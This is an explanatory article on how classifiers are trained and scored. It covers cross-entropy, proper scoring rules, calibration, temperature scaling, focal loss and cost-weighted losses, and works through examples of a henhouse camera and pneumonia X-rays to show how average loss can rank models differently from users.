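# When the average training loss and users disagree about which model is better

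## What a classifier's training loss measures

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long sequences of arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer collects examples with known correct answers and picks a formula, the loss, that scores the model's output on one example (lower is better). An algorithm then changes the parameters in small steps until the average loss over the examples is low. Developers train language models in much the same way. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, treat a language model as a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

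Users judge a model by individual outputs, such as an answer about one photograph or a reply to one question, and don't see its average training loss. They can therefore reject the model with the lower average loss. How this happens depends on what the average measures, which is easiest to follow from a single example.

### One image, three classes

Suppose a camera beside a henhouse takes a picture, and a classifier has to decide whether it shows a cat, a dog or a fox. The last layer of the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. These scores can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of all three so that the probabilities add up to 1.

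| Class | Raw score | e to that power | Probability | Cross-entropy if this is the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| Fox | 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

The model's answer is "cat", the class with the highest probability. Its confidence, meaning the probability of the answer it outputs, is 0.665.

The last column shows the per-example loss that developers use most often for classifiers, called cross-entropy or log loss. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the animal is a cat, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. If it is a fox, the loss is −ln 0.090 = 2.41. Only the correct label's probability enters the formula, so the loss for a picture of a cat doesn't depend on how the remaining 0.335 is divided between dog and fox. The loss is 0 when the correct label's probability is 1,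 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.61 when it is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

A simpler loss, the 0/1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It is closer to what most people mean by being right, but *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024), a textbook on neural networks, explains why training cannot use it directly. A tiny change in the parameters almost never changes the top answer, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show the algorithm which way to change the parameters. Cross-entropy changes smoothly. Its slope with respect to each raw score is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. If the picture shows a fox, the slopes are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and −0.910 for fox, and a training step lowers the first two scores and raises the fox score. The slopes shrink as the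 fox probability nears 1, but they do not reach zero when "fox" becomes the top answer.

### From one loss to an average

Training on n examples means choosing the parameters w that minimise

(1/n) × [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁, w)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ, w))]

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct label, f the model and ℓ the per-example loss. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" is an older word for expected loss. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, describe its use by the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 treated statistical problems as decisions, gave each kind of error a numerical weight and minimised the expected value. The risk is "empirical" because the developer cannot compute the expectation over all future inputs and takes the average over the collected examples instead.

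A low average training loss does not by itself make a classifier useful. Scardapane points out that a look-up table that stores every training label and returns a fixed default for any other input reaches the lowest possible average loss but has no practical value. Developers therefore compare models on a test set that they keep out of training.

When the per-example loss is cross-entropy, the average has a second reading. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the probabilities that the model gives to the n correct labels. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and a factor of 1/n outside the logarithm becomes an nth root inside it, so

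mean cross-entropy = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) = −ln [(p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)].

The average loss is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities the classifier gives to the correct labels. If the correct labels of two pictures get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the losses are 0.223 and 1.609, which average 0.916. The geometric mean of the probabilities is the square root of 0.16, or 0.4, and −ln 0.4 is also 0.916. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 0.5.

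The product inside the brackets is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole set of correct labels if the examples are independent. Minimising mean cross-entropy is therefore the same as maximum likelihood estimation. Language-model researchers usually quote the perplexity, which is the reciprocal of the geometric mean. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* already describes it as the standard measure for comparing language models. In the example it is 1/0.4 = 2.5. A model that spread its probability evenly over N options would have a perplexity of N, so 2.5 corresponds to a choice among two and a half equally likely labels. Nelson (2016), in *Reduced perplexity*, recommends the geometric mean itself as easier to read, because it stays on the same scale as the probabilities.

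The identity also shows that a higher probability on one example can offset a lower probability on another. Halving a correct label's probability adds (ln 2)/n to the mean, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01, and doubling the probability on another example exactly cancels the increase. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same mean cross-entropy as 0.4 and 0.4. Only a probability of exactly 0 for a correct label cannot be offset, because it makes the product 0 and the mean infinite.

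### Proper scoring rules

The logarithm is a good choice despite its severity because it gives a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts. It is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the event's true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) dates the general idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

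For the log loss with two outcomes the proof takes a few lines. Let the event happen with probability q, strictly between 0 and 1, and let the forecaster report p. The expected loss is

E(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

E′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)].

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q and positive when p is above q. The expected loss falls until p reaches q and rises after that, so its only minimum is at the true probability.

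*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected log loss of about 0.61, compared with 0.76 for exaggerating to 0.9 and 0.69 for hedging at 0.5. Even reporting the true probability gives a loss well above zero because the outcome is uncertain, so a high average loss may reflect a hard problem rather than a poor model. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery advise great care in comparing scores from different sets of cases; scores are directly comparable only on the same set.

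Accuracy, the share of right answers, does not reward a model for reporting the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.51 or 0.99 gives the same top answer and the same expected accuracy of 70%. The Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is strictly proper like the log loss, but for two outcomes it cannot exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit.

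When the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, its expected mean over many different inputs is lowest if the model outputs the true probability for every input, and such a model would leave users little to complain about. Real models fall short of this, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For example, suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and one forecaster always reports 1% while another always reports 20%. The expected Brier scores are 0.098 and 0.100, slightly in favour of the 1% forecaster. The expected log losses are 0.47 and 0.36, clearly in favour of the 20% forecaster. Both rules are strictly proper, but log loss penalises a near-certain forecast that turns out wrong more heavily.

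### Calibration and temperature scaling

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

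A finite test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Trained networks are often overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeds their accuracy.

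Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and a calibrated model can still be of little use. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) gives the standard example of a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency of the event. Proper losses penalize this failure to distinguish between cases as well as miscalibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) explains that the expected value of any proper loss splits into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the loss from stating probabilities that do not match the frequencies. Refinement error is the loss from the uncertainty that would remain after correcting every stated probability.

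Suppose 60% of the henhouse pictures show a fox. A model that outputs 0.6 for every picture has no calibration error, so its mean log loss of 0.673 is all refinement error. A better model separates the pictures into two equal halves, with foxes in 90% of one half and 30% of the other, and outputs 0.9 and 0.3 for them. It is also calibrated, and its loss is 0.468. If it output 0.99 and 0.1 instead, its loss would be 0.617, made up of the same 0.468 of refinement error plus 0.149 of calibration error. It would no longer be calibrated, but its loss would still be lower than the first model's.

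Temperature scaling changes a trained classifier's confidence without retraining it. The developer divides all raw scores by one positive constant, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. With T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order, so the top answer is still "cat" and accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among methods that apply a linear formula to the scores, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the top answer. They trace its first use to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

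To choose T, the developer usually freezes the network and minimises mean cross-entropy over labelled examples that were not used in training. There is a single best T as long as the model gets at least one of these examples wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0 and every confidence approaches 1, which is a real risk when the set is small. At the best T, the observed mean cross-entropy equals the mean expected under the model's own probabilities. The developer has again optimised an average, and the same T applies to every input, so it cannot lower the confidence of one bad answer while leaving that of a similar good one unchanged.

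### Three choices inside "the loss"

Talk of "the loss" tends to run together three decisions that a developer or user can make separately.

One decision is how to score a single example. The options include cross-entropy, the Brier score and the 0/1 loss, and the 10% event above shows that the choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

The training loss also depends on how the losses on individual examples are combined into one number. The mean is the usual choice, but the median, the largest loss, or the average over the worst tenth of examples could also be used. Holland and Tanabe treat this choice separately from the design of the per-example loss. They regard the mean as one property of the distribution of losses, and see no reason to look only at it except convenience and precedent.

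Mean cross-entropy is the same however the user acts on the model's output. Suppose the owner of the hens is deciding whether to shut the door, and leaving it open to a fox is twenty times as harmful as shutting it when there is no fox. With a fox probability of 0.09, the expected harm is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 for leaving the door open and 0.91 × 1 = 0.91 for shutting it. The owner should shut the door, although the model's top answer is "cat". Another user might read only the top answer, or pass every picture with a confidence below 0.7 to a person.

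The average loss is the right summary when a unit of loss matters equally on every example and the total harm is the sum of the losses on individual examples. If future inputs also resemble the test set, the total loss over 10,000 uses will be close to 10,000 times the mean, and the user doesn't need to know how the losses are spread. File compression comes very close to meeting these conditions. A program that compresses text using a language model needs about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model assigns probability p, so the file size is the sum of the log losses, and it doesn't matter which tokens took up the space.

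Decision theory offers a more general defence of averaging, but it covers only averages of the user's own utilities. Holland and Tanabe recount John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences between uncertain outcomes obey certain axioms of rationality will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not show that this utility is minus the log loss, and for the owner of the hens it plainly is not.

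A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what people want. Mean cross-entropy on a training set is a proxy in two respects. The training examples stand in for future inputs, and the log loss stands in for the harm an error does to the user. Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure becomes less reliable once people turn it into a target, can also apply to this loss.

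## Two classifiers ranked one way by mean cross-entropy and the other way by users

A classifier that makes a mistake can have a lower mean cross-entropy than one that makes none. Suppose two models classify ten pictures from the henhouse camera, now using only the labels "fox" and "no fox". An answer is right whenever the correct label has a probability above 0.5. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine pictures and 0.01 on the tenth. Model B gives it 0.60 on all ten.

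| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sum of the log losses | 9 × 0.01005 + 4.605 = 4.696 | 10 × 0.5108 = 5.108 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.470 | 0.511 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.098 | 0.160 |

A has the lower mean cross-entropy. The owner of the hens, who sees only the answers, would choose B, because B gets every picture right and A misses one.

A's error on the tenth picture accounts for 98% of its total loss, but A still has the lower mean cross-entropy. Its loss is 4.09 higher than B's on that picture but about 0.50 lower on each of the other nine, for a combined advantage of 4.51 on those nine. The Brier score favours A even more because it limits the penalty for a single error. Scoring each model by its largest loss would put B first.

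The ranking depends on numbers that the owner never looks at. If B gives the correct label the same probability b every time, its mean loss is −ln b. It equals A's mean loss when

−ln b = 0.4696, so b = e^(−0.4696) = 0.625,

which is also the geometric mean of A's ten probabilities. At 0.62 B ranks second and at 0.63 it ranks first, with the same ten right answers. A small change to A would also reverse the order. If A had given the correct label on the tenth picture 0.006 instead of 0.01, its mean loss would have been higher than B's.

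### Ninety-nine right answers and a worse score than a coin

The log loss can also penalize a classifier too heavily when it is nearly always right. For example, a classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 99 of 100 pictures and 10⁻³⁰ on the last. The loss on the last picture is 30 × ln 10 = 69.08, and the other 99 pictures add a total of 0.99, so the mean is 0.701. A coin flip, which in effect gives each of the two labels a probability of 0.5, has a mean loss of 0.693, so it ranks first even though it gets only about 50 pictures right.

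For the owner, an error at 10⁻³⁰ is no worse than an error at 0.01, because in both cases the answer is "no fox" and the door stays open. But the log loss rises by 2.30 each time the probability given to the correct answer shrinks by a factor of ten. A bounded score does help here. The Brier score is 0.010 for the classifier and 0.25 for the coin. A developer could also keep the log loss and set a floor under the probabilities. With a floor of 0.001, the classifier's mean loss would be 0.079.

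### What rescaling fixes

A careful developer would not release either A or B as it stands. A has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 90% of the time, so it is overconfident. B has a confidence of 0.60 and is always right, so it is badly underconfident. Their expected calibration errors are 0.09 and 0.40.

Temperature scaling can correct both models without changing an answer. With two labels, only the difference between the two raw scores matters. For A this difference is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 in favour of its own answer on every picture, so dividing by T leaves A with a single confidence c on all ten pictures. Its mean loss is then

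−0.9 ln c − 0.1 ln(1 − c),

which is lowest at c = 0.9. Reaching that confidence takes T = 2.09 and brings the mean loss down from 0.470 to 0.325. No other temperature does better, because A's confidence is equally high on its right and wrong answers.

For B, the difference between the scores is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. All of B's answers are right, so its loss falls towards 0 as T does, from 0.368 at T = 0.5 to 0.017 at T = 0.1. After rescaling, B has the lower mean cross-entropy and is also the owner's choice. The rankings originally disagreed because B gave its correct answers a probability of only 0.60.

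Ten pictures are too few to justify a temperature near 0. If B's true accuracy were 80%, it would get all ten right about 11% of the time. A cautious developer might use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and set B's confidence to 11/12. B's mean loss would then be 0.087, still far below 0.325.

Rescaling does not always remove the disagreement. Suppose Model C classifies 200 pictures. On 100 of them its confidence is 0.99 and 99 answers are right. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.75 and 75 answers are right. C is already calibrated, so no temperature can lower its mean loss. That loss is 0.309, lower than the 0.325 of the rescaled Model A, but C is right 87% of the time and A is right 90% of the time.

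### Users who want decisions and users who want probabilities

Whether C or the rescaled A is better depends on how the output is used. A is better for a user who has to act on every answer, because it makes 20 errors in 200 pictures and C makes 26. C is better for a user who has time to check 100 of the pictures by eye. That user can check the pictures where C's confidence is 0.75 and accept the rest, which include one error. A's confidence is 0.9 on every picture, so it can't be used to choose which ones to check.

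Some users need the probabilities and have little interest in the top answer. Imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and, before each picture, divides all the money between "fox" and "no fox" in proportion to the model's probabilities. The bookmaker pays two dollars for every dollar on the correct label. Each picture therefore multiplies the bettor's money by twice the probability of the correct label. After the ten pictures the bettor has $9.35 with the original Model A and $6.19 with the original Model B. For this user A really is the better model, and mean cross-entropy is exactly the right measure, because

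ln(final money) = n × (ln 2 − mean cross-entropy).

The bettor would turn $1 into 47 cents using the probabilities from the classifier that got 99 of 100 answers right, but would still have $1 using the coin's probabilities.

Few users bet in this way, but many compare a probability with a threshold, for instance because one kind of error is worse than the other. A user who acts only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 would act on all ten of A's original answers, including the wrong one, and would ignore all of the original B's, although every one was right. B's probabilities are of no use to this user until someone rescales them.

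### Test loss that rises while accuracy improves

Real networks can start to behave less like B and more like A during training. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. When they cut the size of the training steps tenfold partway through, both the error rate and the log loss on the test images dropped. The log loss then rose again, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. A developer who kept the version with the lowest log loss would have given users more wrong answers.

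A two-label example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier gets 71 of 100 test answers right and 29 wrong, all with a confidence of 0.9, so its mean loss is 0.74. More training then corrects two of the wrong answers and raises the confidence of all 100 to 0.99. Accuracy rises to 73%, but the mean loss rises to 1.25 because the 27 remaining errors now have a loss of 4.61 each instead of 2.30.

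Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from few examples*, found the same pattern in medical images. They adapted a 152-layer network to recognise a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In one set of experiments, they trained on 1,280 images and monitored progress on 214 held-out validation images. The validation cross-entropy rose for most of the training, while accuracy and AUC improved. AUC is the probability that a random example of one class gets a higher score than a random example of the other.

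Berk and colleagues suspected that a few confident wrong answers were responsible. They replaced cross-entropy with a "balanced" loss that penalises such answers less heavily, and the validation loss then fell together with the training loss. This supports their explanation, though they say it does not explain why the network gives confident wrong answers. The improvement on the validation images overstates what a user would have gained. They kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, and these versions had an AUC of about 0.81 on the validation images but a median of 0.68 on the test images.

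### Why training keeps raising the confidence

The log loss on a right answer never reaches 0, so training can always lower it further. The easiest way is to scale up all the raw scores, which has the same effect as a temperature below 1. Once the network gets every training example right, scaling up the scores lowers the loss on all of them.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection of photographs with ten classes. They sorted the training images into 25 bins by confidence. By the 300th pass through the data, the network classified every training image correctly. Over the next 50 passes, training kept moving images from lower bins into the highest one.

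Making the scores larger tends to raise the mean loss on test images. If the scores of two labels differ by 4 and that difference doubles to 8, the loss falls from 0.0181 to 0.0003 when the answer is right but rises from 4.02 to 8.00 when it is wrong. The increase from one wrong answer cancels the decrease from about 224 right ones, so the mean test loss goes up unless accuracy is above roughly 99.5%.

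This account fits the design choices that Guo and colleagues linked to overconfidence. Deeper and wider networks, which can more easily fit every training example, were worse calibrated. So were networks with little weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that holds the scores down. When Guo and colleagues increased the penalty, calibration kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They say they cannot claim that these choices cause overconfidence. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) note in *Socrates Loss* that some modern networks are instead underconfident, or overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others, depending on their architecture.

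### How well temperature scaling works

Larger scores are the main problem, so a natural remedy is to divide them by a constant, T. Guo and colleagues found that this works very well. For the 110-layer network, they chose T on 5,000 held-out images and tested it on 10,000 others, and the expected calibration error fell from 12.67% to 0.96%. The error fell in 18 of the 19 combinations of network and dataset they tried, which included news articles and film reviews. The exception was a set of news articles on which the error was already below 1%.

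More flexible corrections often did worse. One of them combines the scores of all the classes using a full table of weights, which has 10,000 entries for 100 classes. It raised the calibration error of the same network to 20.09%, because 5,000 images are too few to fit that many weights.

The expected calibration error is also an average, though, so it can hide a confident mistake. The classifier with 99 right answers out of 100 has a confidence of 0.99 on the right answers and practically 1 on the wrong one. Its average confidence is therefore 0.9901, and its accuracy is 0.99. With all the predictions in one bin, its calibration error is only 0.0001, even though its log loss is worse than a coin flip's.

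*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a measure that reacts to such mistakes, called the calibrated size ratio. It is the sum of 1/(1 − confidence) over all wrong answers, divided by the total number of predictions. For a calibrated model it should be close to 1, and a value well above 1 is a sign of overconfidence. Model A has one wrong answer at 0.99, so its ratio is 100/10 = 10. At 99% confidence, a calibrated model would be expected to make one error in 100 pictures, ten times as many pictures as Model A classified. After rescaling to 0.9, the ratio is exactly 1. Model B makes no errors, so its ratio is 0 before and after rescaling. For the 99-out-of-100 classifier, the ratio is 10²⁸.

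Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied this measure to XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, on 15 datasets. They called a model's confidence risky if the ratio was more than one standard deviation above 1.

| Correction after training | Risky datasets (of 15) | More than three standard deviations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | 11 | 10 |
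| Platt scaling | 3 | 0 |

Isotonic regression maps scores to observed frequencies using a rising step function. If all the held-out examples on the top step are positive, it sets their probability to exactly 1, and a later error on that step incurs an enormous penalty. Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, fits a smooth curve with two parameters and avoids this problem. It looked risky on three of the 15 datasets, but that is close to what chance would produce, since a perfectly calibrated model should exceed one standard deviation about 16% of the time, or on two or three of the 15. These results are for decision trees, and neural networks may behave differently.

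### Focal loss

Developers can also change the loss itself so that training has less reason to raise the confidence. Focal loss is the best-known option. If p is the probability of the correct label, it is

−(1 − p)^γ × ln p,

where γ (gamma) is a number that the developer chooses. With γ = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy. With a larger γ, the factor in front makes the loss very small on examples that the model already gets right with high confidence.

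| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 4.468 |

The mean focal loss is 0.447 for Model A and 0.033 for Model B, so B now ranks first, as it does for the owner. B's hesitation adds very little to its loss, while A's error adds nearly as much as before. Similarly, an example has almost no influence on training once the probability of its correct class is high. Formulas that Mukhoti and colleagues derive show that the slope of the focal loss is about four millionths of the slope of cross-entropy at p = 0.99, but slightly steeper than it at p = 0.01.

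Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability of a fox is 0.9, the expected focal loss is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.77 with γ = 1 and about 0.65 with γ = 3. The top answer is still "fox", but a network that minimised this loss perfectly would be underconfident. In practice, this effect offsets the overconfidence that comes from training, though how closely the two cancel is partly luck.

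Mukhoti and colleagues isolated the effect in a small experiment. They generated points in two classes, flipped 10% of the labels and fitted a two-parameter model, once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss. The line between the classes came out the same, so users who saw only the answers could not have told the models apart. With cross-entropy, however, nearly all the wrong answers had a confidence above 90%, while with focal loss the confidence was much lower.

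In larger networks, focal loss with γ = 3 usually improved calibration. Mukhoti and colleagues measured this with a version of the expected calibration error that puts the same number of predictions in each bin. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, the error was 17.5% with cross-entropy and 5.1% with focal loss. After temperature scaling, the figures were 3.4% and 2.0%, so most of the advantage disappeared. On a set of film reviews, focal loss raised the error from 7.3% to 16.0%. The best temperature for the focal-loss network was 0.5, which means the network had become underconfident.

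### The cost in accuracy

Researchers often say that focal loss improves calibration but leads to more wrong answers. *Towards Accurate and Calibrated Classification* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) proposes a loss meant to avoid this trade-off, called generative cross-entropy. For a picture of a cat, it divides the model's cat probability by the sum of the cat probabilities for all the pictures in the same training batch, then takes the negative logarithm. Giving every picture a high cat probability no longer helps, because it also makes the sum larger.

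Zhan and colleagues trained each combination of network and loss ten times. The table gives the average share of wrong answers on test data. The version of focal loss used here adjusts γ to each example.

| Test data | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Generative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.82% | 5.29% | 4.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.44% | 22.42% | 21.48% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50.85% | 49.35% | 50.84% |
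| Brain scans | 36.78% | 37.89% | 36.44% |
| CIFAR-10 with some classes made rare | 26.62% | 28.43% | 25.35% |

(All rows except the brain scans are for a 50-layer network.)

These numbers do not support a general rule that focal loss reduces accuracy. Across the 11 combinations with the ordinary datasets, it made more errors than cross-entropy in four and fewer in seven, though one of those seven differences was only 0.01 percentage points. Focal loss did better with every network on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where many images are hard to classify. Its disadvantage was clearest when some classes had few training images, where it did worse than cross-entropy with every network that Zhan and colleagues tried.

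Generative cross-entropy had a lower error rate than cross-entropy in nine of the 11 combinations. Before rescaling, it was worse calibrated than focal loss. On CIFAR-100, its calibration error was 11.23%, compared with 5.40% for focal loss and 17.49% for cross-entropy. Zhan and colleagues then sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and fitted a separate temperature for each bin. The calibration errors fell to 1.50%, 1.69% and 1.75%, respectively. With differences this small, a developer who can rescale may as well choose the loss that gives the most right answers.

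Rescaling does not always reduce calibration error. On the brain scans, the cross-entropy network's error rose from 13.57% to 15.59% after rescaling, and the networks trained with the other losses also ended above 15%, so a hospital could not have trusted the probabilities from any of them.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues give two further reasons to address calibration during training. Rescaling needs extra labelled examples, which may not exist. It also leaves the network's parameters unchanged, so another developer who adapts the network to a new task starts with an uncalibrated network. The researchers' own loss adds an "unknown" class. It combines the focal factor with a penalty that applies when any wrong class has a higher probability than "unknown". If a fox picture gets 0.6 for "cat", 0.2 for "fox" and 0.2 for "unknown", the penalty's weight is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The weight drops to 0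 once "unknown" is at least as probable as every wrong class. In tests on four benchmark datasets, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report steadier training and a better balance between accuracy and calibration than with earlier methods.

### Training for the measure that users apply

If users count only right answers, it seems simplest to train for accuracy directly. The 0/1 loss has no slope to train on, so Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Multiclass Neural Network Classifier Criterion with Task Performance Metrics*, replace its jump with a ramp. They place a threshold halfway between the two highest probabilities. As a probability changes near this threshold, the degree to which the example counts as belonging to a class changes gradually. During training they keep steepening the ramp until it is close to the original jump.

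The same method works for other measures that depend only on the counts of right and wrong answers in each class, such as the F1 score. The F1 score combines precision (the share of "fox" answers that are right) with recall (the share of foxes that the model finds). Users often prefer it to accuracy when one class is rare, because a model that never answers "fox" can have high accuracy but has zero recall.

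Li and colleagues compared their losses with cross-entropy on six datasets. On CIFAR-10, training for accuracy gave 76.8% accuracy and cross-entropy gave 75.5%. On a dataset about adults' incomes, training for F1 raised the F1 score from 0.148 to 0.364. But cross-entropy did better on Caltech256, a collection of photographs in many classes, where it gave 33.3% accuracy and training for accuracy gave 31.5%. It also did better on a dataset in which only 0.17% of the examples were positive, with an F1 score of 0.855 compared with 0.824 from training for F1. Li and colleagues attribute the lower F1 score to the small batches used in training, which contain too few positive examples to estimate F1 reliably.

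The networks in this comparison were weak. They misclassified about 24% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 5% for the cross-entropy networks of Zhan and colleagues. The gain might be smaller for a stronger network. A loss fitted to accuracy also doesn't reward honest probabilities, so it suits the hens' owner but not the bettor.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, start from the opposite complaint, that accuracy and AUC treat a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike. Their fragility index looks at every pair made up of one positive and one negative example. The ranking error ε of a pair is the negative example's score minus the positive example's score, so it is above 0 when the pair is in the wrong order. In its basic form, the index is the number k for which

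average of e^(ε/k) over all pairs = 1.

The exponential gives large errors much more weight than small ones, and a higher index means more confident mistakes.

In their example, two classifiers both give the two positive cases 0.6 and 0.9. The first gives the two negative cases 0.2 and 0.7, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both have an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.75, but the index is 0.073 for the first and 0.163 for the second, whose mistake is more confident. The index therefore distinguishes two classifiers that accuracy and AUC score equally, but it adds nothing to mean cross-entropy here, which also separates them, at 0.511 and 0.583.

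The index would not help to choose between Models A and B either. Suppose five of the ten pictures show foxes and A misses one of them. A gives "fox" a probability of 0.01 on the missed fox and on each of the five pictures without a fox. The missed fox ties with each of those five pictures, no pair is in the wrong order, and the index is 0. It is also 0 for B. The index does not reflect A's confident mistake because it compares pictures with one another, rather than comparing each probability with the correct label.

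Cui and colleagues also train models to keep fragility low. They first minimise the ordinary average loss, then let it rise by 5% to 15% to make the model less sensitive to changes in the data. They tested this on the records of 918 heart patients, with some training labels flipped to imitate errors. Over 100 random splits, accuracy and AUC stayed close to those of ordinary training, and the fragility index was generally lower. In a simulated clinic that sent uncertain cases to a doctor, one of the two fragility-based models had the lowest average cost in almost every setting. The ordinary models in this comparison minimised the hinge loss, which penalises answers that are wrong or only narrowly right, so the experiment doesn't show how much a clinic would gain over a classifier trained with cross-entropy and then rescaled.

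## Pneumonia on chest X-rays: putting the cost of errors into the loss

A doctor reading a chest X-ray faces the same kind of decision as the owner of the hens, with more at stake. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary test or treatment, while a missed pneumonia can kill the patient. Ordinary cross-entropy does not account for this difference. If the correct label gets a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00 whether that label is "pneumonia" or "healthy".

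Doctors' decisions give some idea of how much worse it is to miss pneumonia than to raise a false alarm. In *Lecture 3*, Autor (2026) describes a study by the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 3,199 radiologists and 4.7 million cases in the US veterans' health system. On average, the radiologists acted as if one missed pneumonia were as bad as 6.7 false alarms. Experiments with classifiers sometimes assume a much higher ratio, such as 99 to 1.

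The ratio determines when to treat. Comparing expected costs, as for the henhouse door, makes treatment the better choice when the probability of pneumonia is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

This threshold is 13% for a ratio of 6.7 to 1 and 1% for a ratio of 99 to 1. A developer can build the ratio into the loss before training or apply it to the predictions afterwards.

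### Weighting the loss or adjusting the predictions

The usual method is class-weighted cross-entropy, which multiplies the loss on each example by a weight for its correct class. With weights of 99 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 297 on a pneumonia X-ray and 3.00 on a healthy one. Including 99 copies of every pneumonia X-ray in the training data has much the same effect. Developers also use weights when one class is rare, often setting each weight to 1 divided by the class's share of the training data.

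A network trained with these weights should not output the true probability. If the true probability is q and the network outputs p, the expected weighted loss is

−99q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected log loss for an event with probability 99q / (99q + 1 − q). The log loss is strictly proper, so the best output is exactly that number. With any number of classes, the best output for class y is

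(w_y × q_y) / (w₁ × q₁ + … + w_m × q_m),

where the w's are the weights and the q's are the true probabilities. For a patient with a 5% probability of pneumonia, the result is

(99 × 0.05) / (99 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 4.95 / 5.90 = 0.84.

The top answer is therefore "pneumonia", as it should be with a treatment threshold of 1%. A patient with exactly a 1% chance of pneumonia gets an output of 0.5.

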